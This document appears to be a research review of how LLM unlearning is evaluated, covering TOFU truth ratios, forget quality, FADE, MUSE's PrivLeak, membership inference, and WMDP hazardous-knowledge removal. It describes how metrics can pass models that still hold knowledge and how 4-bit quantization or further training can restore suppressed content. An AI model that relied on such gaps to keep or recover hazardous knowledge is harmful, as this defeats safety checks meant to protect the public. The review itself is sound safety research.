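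*average length-normalized probability of the wrong answers ÷ length-normalized probability of the paraphrased right answer*

Length normalization is needed to compare short answers with long ones. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers look less likely. An answer of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of 0.0625. Maini and colleagues raise this total to the power of one divided by the number of tokens, here one quarter, which brings it back to 0.5.

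The paraphrase matters because training on the original sentence may have made its exact wording unusually likely. Maini and colleagues wanted to detect knowledge that remains after a model stops repeating the exact words.

Suppose that, before unlearning, a model gives the right answer a normalized probability of 0.40 and the wrong answers an average of 0.08. The truth ratio is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2, so the model clearly favors the right answer. If unlearning lowers the right answer's probability to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.8, and the model hardly distinguishes between right and wrong answers. If that probability falls to 0.02, the ratio is 4, which means the model gives a typical wrong answer four times the probability of the right one. We wouldn't expect a model that never saw the forget set to consistently rate right answers so far below wrong ones. A ratio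 this high is therefore a sign of over-unlearning, which means suppressing the forget set so strongly that the model behaves unlike one that never saw it.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with a retrained model's rather than with a fixed target of 1, because a model never trained on Montenegro's profile might still assign a higher probability to historical fiction than to some of the alternatives. Maini and colleagues preferred truth ratios to plain probabilities because two models trained from different random starting points, both without the data, can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer.

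Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temper-Then-Tilt* that earlier work often uses "truth ratio" for both the ratio itself and an inverted form, which is 1 minus the ratio, with negative results set to zero. TOFU uses the inverted form to measure whether a model has kept the knowledge it should keep. A reported truth ratio of 0.8 can therefore mean that a model barely prefers the truth (the ratio itself) or strongly prefers it (the inverted form).

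Sources also differ on which average the truth ratio formula should use. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) notes that TOFU's creators confirmed it should be a geometric mean, although their paper printed an arithmetic one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and the five wrong answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The arithmetic mean of the wrong answers is 0.08, which gives a truth ratio of 0.2, while the geometric mean is about 0.063, which gives about 0.16. Block and colleagues still print the arithmetic version in 2026.

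Truth ratios can also look good in a badly damaged model. When Block and colleagues used RMU to remove 5% of TOFU's authors, the model's truth ratios passed the comparison with the retrained model. But its ROUGE-L score on the authors it was supposed to retain fell from 0.995 to 0.04. This failure showed up in text overlap but not in the truth ratio, which supports Maini and colleagues' decision to use both.

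### A resemblance to multiple choice

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) defines WMDP's accuracy score as the fraction of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Like the truth ratio, this score compares a right answer with wrong ones and does not measure what the model would write on its own.

Multiple-choice tests of language models are older than TOFU, so the resemblance does not show that one metric came from the other. TOFU also contains a metric closer to WMDP's score. For questions about real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues treat the answers as options and calculate the right answer's share of their combined probability.

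The table below applies all of these measures to the invented example, assuming three wrong options with a probability of 0.08 each.

| Probability of the right answer | Truth ratio | Inverted truth ratio | Right answer's share | Multiple-choice result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 63% | Correct |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 29% | Correct |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0 | 8% | Wrong |

Multiple choice records only which option is most probable, so it gives the same result in the first two rows, although the model has lost most of its preference for the truth. It also depends on the most probable wrong answer, while the truth ratio depends on the average of the wrong answers. If the three wrong options in the second row had probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, their average would still be 0.08 and the truth ratio would still be 0.8, but the model would pick a wrong option.

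Averaging over more than a thousand questions recovers some of the lost information, because as the margins shrink, wrong options overtake right ones on more questions and accuracy falls. Accuracy also needs no reference model, since guessing gives a fixed baseline of 25%. An evaluator can calculate a truth ratio from a single model too, but would not know what value to expect from a model that never had the knowledge.

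Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the margin between the scores for right and wrong options would give evaluators some information about hazardous knowledge. NPO pushed the model's scores for options A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, while RMU kept them closer to the original model's scores but changed their order. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it was nearly the same for both, at 28% and 27%. The margin would probably show it, but would not show that the NPO model had begun to write nonsense.

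Measuring this gap on WMDP would be easy, because evaluators' software already calculates a probability for every option in order to pick the highest. If evaluators score only the letters A to D, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do, each option is a single token and needs no length normalization. *EvoMU* (2026) draws much the same distinction as Turani and colleagues when it describes WMDP as a test of "targeted capability suppression rather than memorization removal". That distinction is a reason to care less about exact wording, but how much more probability a model assigns to right answers than to wrong ones still matters, because it is at least as relevant to capability as to memorization.

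### When the reference answer changes the result

ROUGE-L and the truth ratio both depend on an answer chosen in advance. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how much that choice matters in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They removed 1% of TOFU's authors from a model with eight billion weights using gradient ascent, a simple method that trains a model to find the forget set less likely. They calculated forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where zero is the best score and large negative numbers are bad.

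On TOFU's paraphrased answers, the model's score rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, a large apparent improvement. When Cho and colleagues substituted the original answers, the same unlearned model scored −31.05. It still assigned high probability to the original sentences and could recite some of them. Asked about one author's parents, it repeated the original answer word for word, saying that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

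This model would have failed TOFU's test anyway. Its score of −5.03 is far below the usual threshold for forget quality, a p-value of 0.05, which is about −1.3 on this scale. The experiment therefore shows that an improving score can mislead, not that a model that recites its training data can meet TOFU's standard. Cho and colleagues found a similar drop when they removed 10% of the authors. They conclude that adding more reference answers would help but would not be enough, and they propose FADE, a metric that compares answers the models generate themselves.

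The paraphrase was supposed to make the test harder to fool. Maini and colleagues worried about a model that no longer repeats the original sentence but still knows the fact, and a paraphrase works well for detecting such a model. Cho and colleagues found the reverse, a model that seemed to have changed when tested on the paraphrase but still repeated the original. A VerbMem test or a plain ROUGE-L score would have caught it.

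Multiple-choice accuracy has the same weakness in principle, since every WMDP question offers one wording of the right answer. Li and colleagues' rule against training on the test questions partly guards against this, but *EvoMU* does not follow it. *EvoMU* uses WMDP's biology questions both as its forget set and to measure forgetting, which it scores by the fall in accuracy. A model trained this way could learn to avoid the correct option as WMDP words it and still explain the same fact when asked differently.

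## Does privacy leakage matter when the knowledge is hazardous?

Privacy leakage matters much less for hazardous knowledge than for personal data. PrivLeak, MUSE's privacy-leakage score, indicates whether an outsider could tell that a text was once in the training data. A patient may need to keep that secret, but a developer who removes weapons knowledge usually has no reason to hide that the model was trained on it. None of the nine hazardous-knowledge evaluations gives this as its reason for omitting the score. It is a good reason only if the knowledge is actually gone, which PrivLeak does not reliably show.

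### How membership inference works

Membership inference usually starts from a model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an attacker who finds an unusually low loss on a text guesses that the model was trained on it.

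Some texts have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) describes several refinements that try to account for this. One of them, Min-K%, which MUSE uses, averages the loss over only the hardest few percent of tokens.

The effect of training on a sentence is much clearer in the loss on its hardest tokens than in the average loss over all of them. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and a model that never saw it gives eight of them a probability of 0.5 and the other two, a surname and a date, a probability of 0.01. The average loss is 1.48 over all ten tokens and 4.61 over the hardest 20%. If training on the sentence raises the two low probabilities to 0.3, the average loss falls by 0.68 over all ten tokens and by 3.40 over the hardest 20%.

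To measure how well the test works, Lee and colleagues compare the forget set with held-out texts, which come from the same source but were never used to train the model. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

An AUC of 1 usually means the attacker always picks out the training text, but MUSE reverses the scale. Its AUC is in effect the share of pairs in which the forget-set text has a higher loss than the held-out text. Before unlearning, almost every forget-set article has a lower loss than the held-out articles, so the AUC is close to 0. This still amounts to a nearly perfect attack, because the attacker can reverse the guesses.

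### Calculating PrivLeak

PrivLeak compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained reference model's:

*PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model*

Lee and colleagues report the result as a percentage and count anything from −5% to 5% as a pass. They compare the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's rather than with a fixed 0.5, because even a model trained on neither the forget set nor the held-out texts may score the two slightly differently. On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47.

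The table below gives invented results for a case in which the retrained model's AUC is exactly 0.5.

| Unlearned model's AUC | Calculation | PrivLeak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.01 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | −98% | Unlearning has had almost no effect |
| 0.30 | (0.30 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | −40% | Under-unlearning |
| 0.51 | (0.51 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | +2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | (0.90 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | +80% | Over-unlearning |

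### Why over-unlearning is a privacy failure

A model that never saw a patient's record should have about the same loss on it as on any other patient's. If the loss on that record is far higher, an attacker can infer that someone deliberately suppressed it, which means the patient was in the training data and probably had the disease. PrivLeak therefore penalizes abnormally high loss as well as abnormally low loss.

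An abnormally high loss on papers about a pathogen reveals that the developer tried to remove the subject from the model. The developer may have already announced this, and the disclosure exposes no patient's data. A safety evaluator wants to know whether the model can still help someone misuse the pathogen.

MUSE's results on news articles show how far the two judgments can differ. In the table, the recitation score is MUSE's VerbMem metric, and the two question scores are its KnowMem metric.

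| Model | Recitation of deleted articles | Questions on deleted articles | Questions on retained articles | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8% |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |
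| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |

Task vectors, a method that overtrains a model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, achieved nothing here. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set cut recitation sharply and lowered the question score to about the retrained model's level. Both methods score about equally badly on PrivLeak. If the articles had been hazardous, a safety evaluator would clearly have preferred the gradient ascent model, apart from the damage to its other knowledge.

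NPO's result shows that a high PrivLeak does not prove forgetting. By PrivLeak, the model had forgotten too much, because it assigned abnormally low probability to the articles' wording. But it still answered many of the questions about the articles, so by KnowMem it had forgotten too little.

Gradient ascent alone came closest to passing the PrivLeak test, but the resulting model could no longer answer anything. The damage probably raised the model's loss on both deleted and held-out articles, which left an attacker little to distinguish them by. A PrivLeak near zero therefore doesn't show that a model still works.

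### Could the trace help an adversary?

Visible signs of removal might be dangerous in themselves if they show an adversary where to look, and there is good evidence that such signs exist in models unlearned for safety. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize models that had unlearned WMDP material with RMU or NPO. They report over 90% accuracy even from prompts unrelated to the removed subject, and found larger models easier to detect. They also found that a model's outputs can show whether a query belongs to the forget set. They warn that someone who knows a model has been unlearned might try to reverse-engineer what it forgot.

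In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. They argue that a model can reveal what its developer removed even if nobody can retrieve the content, and that this may expose the developer's internal policies.

An adversary gains little from learning that a model has undergone unlearning for biology if the developer says so publicly. Learning which texts the developer targeted is more useful, but as Duan and colleagues point out, membership inference only works on candidate texts that the attacker already has. An adversary who has many papers but can't tell which ones matter might use the trace to identify those an expert considered dangerous. That risk is real but fairly narrow, and it is greatest when the forget set is both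 secret and specific. The trace might also encourage an adversary to try to recover the knowledge. The harm would then depend on whether the attempt succeeded, which a recovery test measures directly.

Even an evaluator concerned about the trace that unlearning leaves would have little use for PrivLeak. The score compares forget-set texts with held-out texts from the same source. In WMDP, the forget set only represents a subject, so a good method should suppress other papers on that subject just as strongly. The loss would then rise on both groups, the AUC would stay near 0.5, and the model would score very well on PrivLeak even if it was obvious that the developer had removed biology. Comparing the model's behavior on hazardous and ordinary questions would address this concern better.

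### Why PrivLeak is hard to calculate for WMDP

To use PrivLeak for WMDP, an evaluator would have to repeat a model's expensive initial training to get a reference model, and would also need held-out papers. Using papers published after the model's training could mislead, because newer texts differ in their wording and a test can seem to detect training data when it is detecting dates. Duan and colleagues found that using newer texts this way probably explains much of the apparent success of earlier membership tests. MUSE avoids the problem by randomly dividing articles from the same period.

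Even with suitable texts, the test may have almost nothing to detect. Duan and colleagues ran five membership tests on models with up to 12 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a public text collection whose held-out portion is known. Most AUCs were below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect attack. On the largest model, Min-K% scored 0.512 for PubMed Central papers and 0.683 for GitHub text. WMDP's biology and cybersecurity forget sets come from similar sources.

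On MUSE's reversed scale, 0.512 becomes 0.488. If a retrained model scored 0.5, the original model's PrivLeak would be −2.4%, which is a pass. A model that had not been unlearned, and still had all its biology knowledge, could therefore meet MUSE's privacy standard. The GitHub figure would give a PrivLeak of about −37%, so the metric would be more informative for cybersecurity.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak results. First, developers usually train large models on enormous datasets only about once, while the successful attacks in earlier research often involved models trained on the same data more than ten times. Second, held-out texts overlap with training texts. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out PubMed Central samples also occur in the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in a training text, the tests classified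 it as unseen with high confidence. Membership inference, like text overlap, can therefore miss knowledge that a model retains in different words.

Stronger tests exist, but they need a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. To attack one model, they compared its loss on each text with the losses of 128 others, some of which had trained on that text. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions and was only 0.553 for the largest model. The attack worked better when training data was repeated, and for one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

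Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily an attacker could identify a training text and how easily someone could extract it from the model. This matters more to a safety evaluator than the low AUCs do, because even an excellent membership test might be a poor predictor of whether the model would output the content.

Pooling evidence across many documents may solve part of the problem. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models, but only with multiple documents. WMDP's forget sets are large collections, so a pooled test might be practical. But it would establish whether a collection of biology papers was in the training data, which is not what a safety evaluator is trying to find out.

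### Membership tests without a retrained model

Another benchmark, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), already uses membership tests under conditions much like WMDP's. Its task is to make released models forget famous people such as Stephen King, given only the person's name and the original model. Jin, Cao and colleagues argue that finding every training document that mentions a celebrity would be very hard, and that giving sensitive documents to an unlearning method could leak them again.

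RWKU includes four membership tests, among them plain loss and Min-K%, but no retrained model. Jin and colleagues mainly report the loss on passages about the target person and on unrelated passages. They treat a higher loss on passages about the target as better, and say that it should be well above the loss on unrelated ones. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with answers scored by ROUGE-L recall.

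| Method | Loss on passages about the person | Loss on unrelated passages | Direct questions | Fill-in-the-blank questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226.7 | 230.4 | 76.4 | 85.9 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 1,640.9 | 766.2 | 36.5 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 278.9 | 263.2 | 21.0 | 33.4 |
| Training to say "I do not know the answer" | 222.7 | 226.6 | 13.4 | 72.7 |

Gradient ascent raised the loss about sevenfold, yet the model answered more questions than the NPO model, whose loss had barely changed. A very high loss evidently doesn't measure how much knowledge was removed. But an unchanged loss can be a useful warning to safety evaluators that knowledge may remain. The model trained to say it doesn't know looks best on direct questions, but its loss hardly changed, and it could still fill in most of the blanks.

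MUSE would probably treat a sevenfold rise in loss as over-unlearning, but RWKU has no retrained model to show where the loss should stop. Its comparison also lacks texts known to be absent from the training data, since Jin and colleagues label both groups as members of that data. The result therefore can't establish whether the person's data now looks absent. It does measure how unlikely text about that person is under the model, and whether the model has also become worse at predicting unrelated text. Yoon and colleagues accordingly interpret RWKU as a test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, not of whether it matches a retrained one. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) still uses *RWKU*'s terminology, describing these tests as checking whether the knowledge appears to have been part of the model's initial training.

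Suppression is close to what safety evaluators want. They could measure the loss on papers about a hazardous subject without a retrained model or a list of training documents. PrivLeak's need for both explains why it is missing from WMDP evaluations, but not why simpler loss measurements are missing too.

### How compression can reverse the result

Operators often store a model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to unlearned models. The table gives some of their results on MUSE's news articles.

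| Model | PrivLeak, full precision | PrivLeak, 4 bits | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | −99.8% | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | −2.2% | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 87.1% | −99.1% | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 107.2% | −99.8% | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO alone | 14.5% | −71.6% | 0.0 | 16.2 |

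At 4 bits, the second NPO model in the table looks better only because it had lost all its other knowledge at full precision. The NPO model that was also trained on the retain set reproduced the deleted articles almost as well as the compressed original. Compression alone doesn't create the leak, since the retrained model's PrivLeak hardly changed. Storing the weights in 8 bits made little difference to the unlearned models.

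Zhang and colleagues explain that unlearning methods usually change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the model. Compression rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, so the original and unlearned weights often end up the same.

All of these unlearned models already failed MUSE's ±5% standard at full precision, and compression turned their apparent over-unlearning into under-unlearning. A safety evaluator who regards over-unlearning as harmless might therefore have accepted the model with a PrivLeak of 107.2%, which could recite almost nothing, even though the articles were still recoverable from its weights.

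Dorna and colleagues cite the reversal as evidence that PrivLeak may be unreliable. But the score may have been correct for both versions of the model, since the compressed one did leak. Even then, the first score would not show that the knowledge was gone.

### What passing a membership test proves

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a more general argument against that inference. Membership tests learn to separate training texts from texts the model never saw, but an unlearned text belongs to neither group, because the developer has trained the model away from it. An attacker's failure to recognize it as training data therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. Sun and colleagues conclude that such audits are systematically too optimistic. PrivLeak partly avoids the problem by penalizing abnormally high loss, which a test looking only for signs of membership would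 count as success.

Averages can also hide individual failures. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, object that most evaluations test randomly chosen samples, even though some samples are much more exposed than others. When they targeted vulnerable seven-word sequences, they identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The same objection applies to PrivLeak because AUC is an average over pairs of deleted and held-out texts. If half the deleted texts had a lower loss than every held-out text and the other half had a higher loss than every held-out text, the AUC would be 0.5. If the retrained model's AUC were also 0.5, PrivLeak would be zero, its ideal score, even though an attacker could recognize every deleted text.

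Some privacy attacks are irrelevant when the knowledge is hazardous. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing a model from before the deletion with one retrained without the data. Even full retraining may therefore not protect a patient's deleted data. But an adversary who wants hazardous knowledge and still has access to the earlier model can query that model directly, without the attack.

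A developer removing hazardous knowledge may have a better reason to run membership tests on the retained data. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) found that deletion can make this data easier to identify. In one experiment, an attack recognized 72.3% of the retained images before a model was retrained without the forget set, and 83.4% afterwards. That experiment used an image classifier, so it doesn't establish that removing biology papers from a language model would expose anyone. If it did, it would expose people whose personal data the developer never meant to affect, and neither WMDP accuracy nor MMLU would detect it.

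## Is a model retrained without the data the right yardstick for safety?

A model retrained without the data may still be dangerous, so it is the wrong target for safety, but it is a useful point of comparison. Safety researchers have begun to build their own reference models by filtering a whole subject out of the training data. They use these models mainly to judge how hard it is to restore removed knowledge, which similarity measures from privacy research do not capture.

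### What equivalence to retraining means

The starting weights and the order of the training data are random, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. A comparison with "the" retrained model is therefore a comparison with all the models that retraining might produce.

Yoon and colleagues state the standard formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D except F. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of D and F:

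*distribution of models after unlearning F = distribution of models trained on R*

It is approximate if:

*distance between the two distributions ≤ τ*

Here τ is a tolerance that researchers choose. They can measure the distance between the models' weights or between their behavior, in many reasonable ways, but the baseline is always a model trained on R.

A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any property that a model might have:

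*P(unlearned model has it) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has it) + δ*

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 10% of retrained models would answer a question correctly. Then between about 8% and 12% of unlearned models must answer it correctly.

If 90% of retrained models can answer a question about a weapon, the same limits require that between about 88% and 92% of unlearned models can answer it too. A method that cut this share to zero would violate the standard, because the standard sets a minimum as well as a maximum.

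### Forget quality

TOFU's forget quality tests whether the unlearned and retrained models are equivalent in one aspect of behavior, the truth ratio, which compares the likelihood of wrong answers with that of the right one. An evaluator calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set with each model. For any value, the evaluator can then find the share of each model's ratios at or below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, compared with 40% of the retrained model's, and no other value gives a wider gap, the test statistic is 0.2.

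Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually look for a small p-value as evidence that two groups differ, but here a p-value above 0.05 is a pass. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, especially with few questions.

TOFU has 20 questions per author. The table gives the approximate p-value for a gap of 0.2 with each of its three forget sets.

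| Authors removed | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 40 | 0.40 | Pass |
| 10 (5%) | 200 | 0.0007 | Fail |
| 20 (10%) | 400 | 0.0000002 | Fail |

The same gap passes the test easily when two authors are removed but fails it badly when twenty are. This makes results like those of Turani and colleagues hard to interpret. Their method's forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.77 after removing 1% of the authors (two) and 0.0014 after removing 5% (ten). The method may cope worse with ten authors than with two, but the p-values alone cannot establish that.

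Forget quality therefore measures how confidently a statistician could tell two models apart, not how much dangerous knowledge either of them has. It ignores direction, so a model fails whether it has far less knowledge than the reference or far more. It also covers only behavior. Turani and colleagues' method leaves the weights unchanged, and they say that the forgotten content is still in them. They intend the method for services that keep the weights private. An adversary who obtained the weights would have the original model, however well the method scored on forget quality.

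### Comparing whole distributions with FADE

FADE, the metric that Cho and colleagues propose, removes the dependence on answers chosen in advance. Each model writes 100 answers to every question, and the evaluator calculates how likely each answer is under both models:

*FADE = average of log(P retrained ÷ P unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(P unlearned ÷ P retrained) over the unlearned model's answers*

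Suppose a question about an author's genre has only two possible answers. The retrained model outputs "historical fiction" 60% of the time and "romance" 40%, while the unlearned model outputs them 90% and 10% of the time. The first average is 0.31, the second is 0.23, and FADE is 0.54. FADE would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

Retrained models also differ from one another, so Cho and colleagues trained three from different random starting points and used the FADE between them as a realistic minimum. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU reached that minimum. With gradient ascent, FADE rose as unlearning went on. Another method came close to the ideal forget quality after removing 10% of the authors, but its FADE was still above the minimum.

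Examples from Cho and colleagues explain the gap. When asked what one author's father did for a living, the retrained models made similar guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives". A model treated with another method sometimes replied that the subject was outside its understanding. Cho and colleagues count both responses as failures because a model that had never seen the profile would have guessed.

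If the question were about a pathogen, a safety evaluator would probably prefer the refusal to a plausible guess. Even the gibberish would be harmless, though it might mean the model had become less useful. FADE tests equivalence more thoroughly than forget quality does, but that does not necessarily make it a better test of safety.

### Four reasons to do without the reference

None of the nine hazardous-knowledge evaluations explains why it has no retrained reference model. Bogen et al. and Barez et al., who write about the limits of unlearning in general, make points that suggest four possible reasons.

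The most familiar objection to this yardstick is the cost of retraining. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch throws away all the effort that went into the existing model. Some exact unlearning methods need less retraining, but a developer has to plan for them before the original training, so they can't help with a finished model such as Llama 3 405B. But privacy researchers face the same cost, and TOFU avoids it by fine-tuning models on profiles of invented authors. Safety researchers could have done much the same with an invented technical subject.

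Both fields also face a related difficulty because developers now train models in several stages, each with different data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the order of those stages changes how a model responds to unlearning. A method that uses only the forget set, without the training history, therefore can't match retraining in every case. This is a problem with the method, and comparison with a retrained model is still a valid way to detect it.

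A more specific obstacle is that there is no complete list of hazardous documents. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data is hazardous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Most of it isn't, so someone has to decide which documents to exclude from subjects as broad as synthetic biology. If they exclude few, the retrained model will know nearly as much as the original, and if they exclude many, it will lack ordinary biology. An unlearned model could match its reference perfectly in either case, but the match would depend more on which documents were excluded than on how well the unlearning method worked.

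The same facts can also survive in other texts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people had photographed the character. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. Such knowledge is acceptable after a deletion request, but counts as a failure if it concerns a pathogen.

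Finally, a dangerous ability may not come from any hazardous document. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which may be a specific fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost its descriptions of security exploits might reconstruct one from basic programming concepts. No reasonable forget set would then produce a harmless reference model. Bogen and colleagues add that the danger depends on the user, since someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one innocuous detail explained.

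Safety evaluators don't have a reference model because retraining is expensive and they lack a list of the data to remove. But even if retraining were free and the list were perfect, the retrained model could still learn hazardous facts from other sources or work them out by combining harmless knowledge. These are better reasons not to use it as the yardstick for safety.

An unlearned model can match a model retrained without the data and still keep most of its hazardous knowledge. In a hypothetical case, a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about a pathogen. An evaluator lists 500 papers to remove, but a model retrained without them still answers 66%, because textbooks and review articles cover most of the same ground. An unlearned model that also answers 66%, with the same truth ratios and the same range of written answers, would have perfect forget quality and a FADE no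 higher than the baseline. A method that cut accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing would be much safer but would probably fail both tests.

### Should WMDP count as unlearning?

In a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues argue that the term "machine unlearning" should refer only to deletion. They classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression instead. Lower accuracy on WMDP's questions is not evidence that a model resembles one trained without a particular set of documents.

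They are concerned with more than the name, because a benchmark that rewards a model for not answering will favor methods that block answers. They imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still solve other problems better because of what it had learned. Only a comparison with a model never trained on the data would reveal the remaining benefit. They also criticize later papers that use TOFU without its retrained model and treat failure to repeat an answer as successful unlearning.

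The paper replies to five objections. One is that people reasonably describe removing a dangerous subject as making a model forget. Yoon and colleagues agree that the work is valuable, but answer that it enforces a policy and does not delete data. They also respond to the suggestion of keeping the word with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", which they call a reasonable compromise if each term came with its own standard of evidence. That would resolve most of the dispute about vocabulary, because safety researchers could keep a word they already use without letting a WMDP score pass as proof of deletion.

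Another objection is that retraining a large model is infeasible. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be difficult and still be distinct. A researcher can use a stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before training on the data began, or can make a more modest claim. This is right, but a version saved before the data appeared is of little use if hazardous material is scattered throughout training.

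The remaining two objections matter more for safety. The first is that it is enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this where exposure is the only concern, but note that further training or compression can restore suppressed knowledge. The second is that a retrained model may still give the forbidden answer or invent a false one. They reply that deletion was never guaranteed to prevent either, and that requiring strict silence is a policy goal, separate from deletion.

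That last reply is consistent, but anyone who makes it concedes the safety evaluator's main point, that perfect deletion can leave a dangerous model. Calling WMDP a test of capability suppression is accurate but doesn't establish how much suppression is enough. Yoon and colleagues more helpfully recommend giving the retrained model the same recovery tests as the unlearned one. If knowledge returns more easily in the unlearned model, some of it was probably still there. The retrained model is then an experimental control, so evaluators don't have to assume it is safe.

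The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* takes almost the reverse position. It requires at least equivalence to retraining for hazardous knowledge. Although that standard came from privacy research, the survey requires only that a method weaken the model's internal representation of personal data. None of the methods it reviews achieves equivalence to retraining. The survey warns that an adversary with the weights can recover knowledge that a method has only hidden. But equivalence guarantees only that no trace of the forget set remains, so the adversary may still find the same knowledge if the model also learned it from other data.

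### Models that never learned the subject

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference better suited to safety, an "oracle model" trained on the original data after perfectly filtering out everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Filtering out too much is an error for the privacy reference, which should lack only certain documents, but may be a sensible precaution when the goal is to remove a whole subject.

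In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch for WMDP's biology material, though perfect filtering was not possible. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A separate language model compiled a list of terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The stronger of two filters removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weaker filter used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the terms had flagged, and removed 5.0% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

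The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on WMDP's standard biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues compared models on harder versions of the test, which left out questions that were easy to answer by spotting patterns in the options. The filtered models performed at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking would therefore have looked like the better safeguard if the models had been judged by multiple choice alone.

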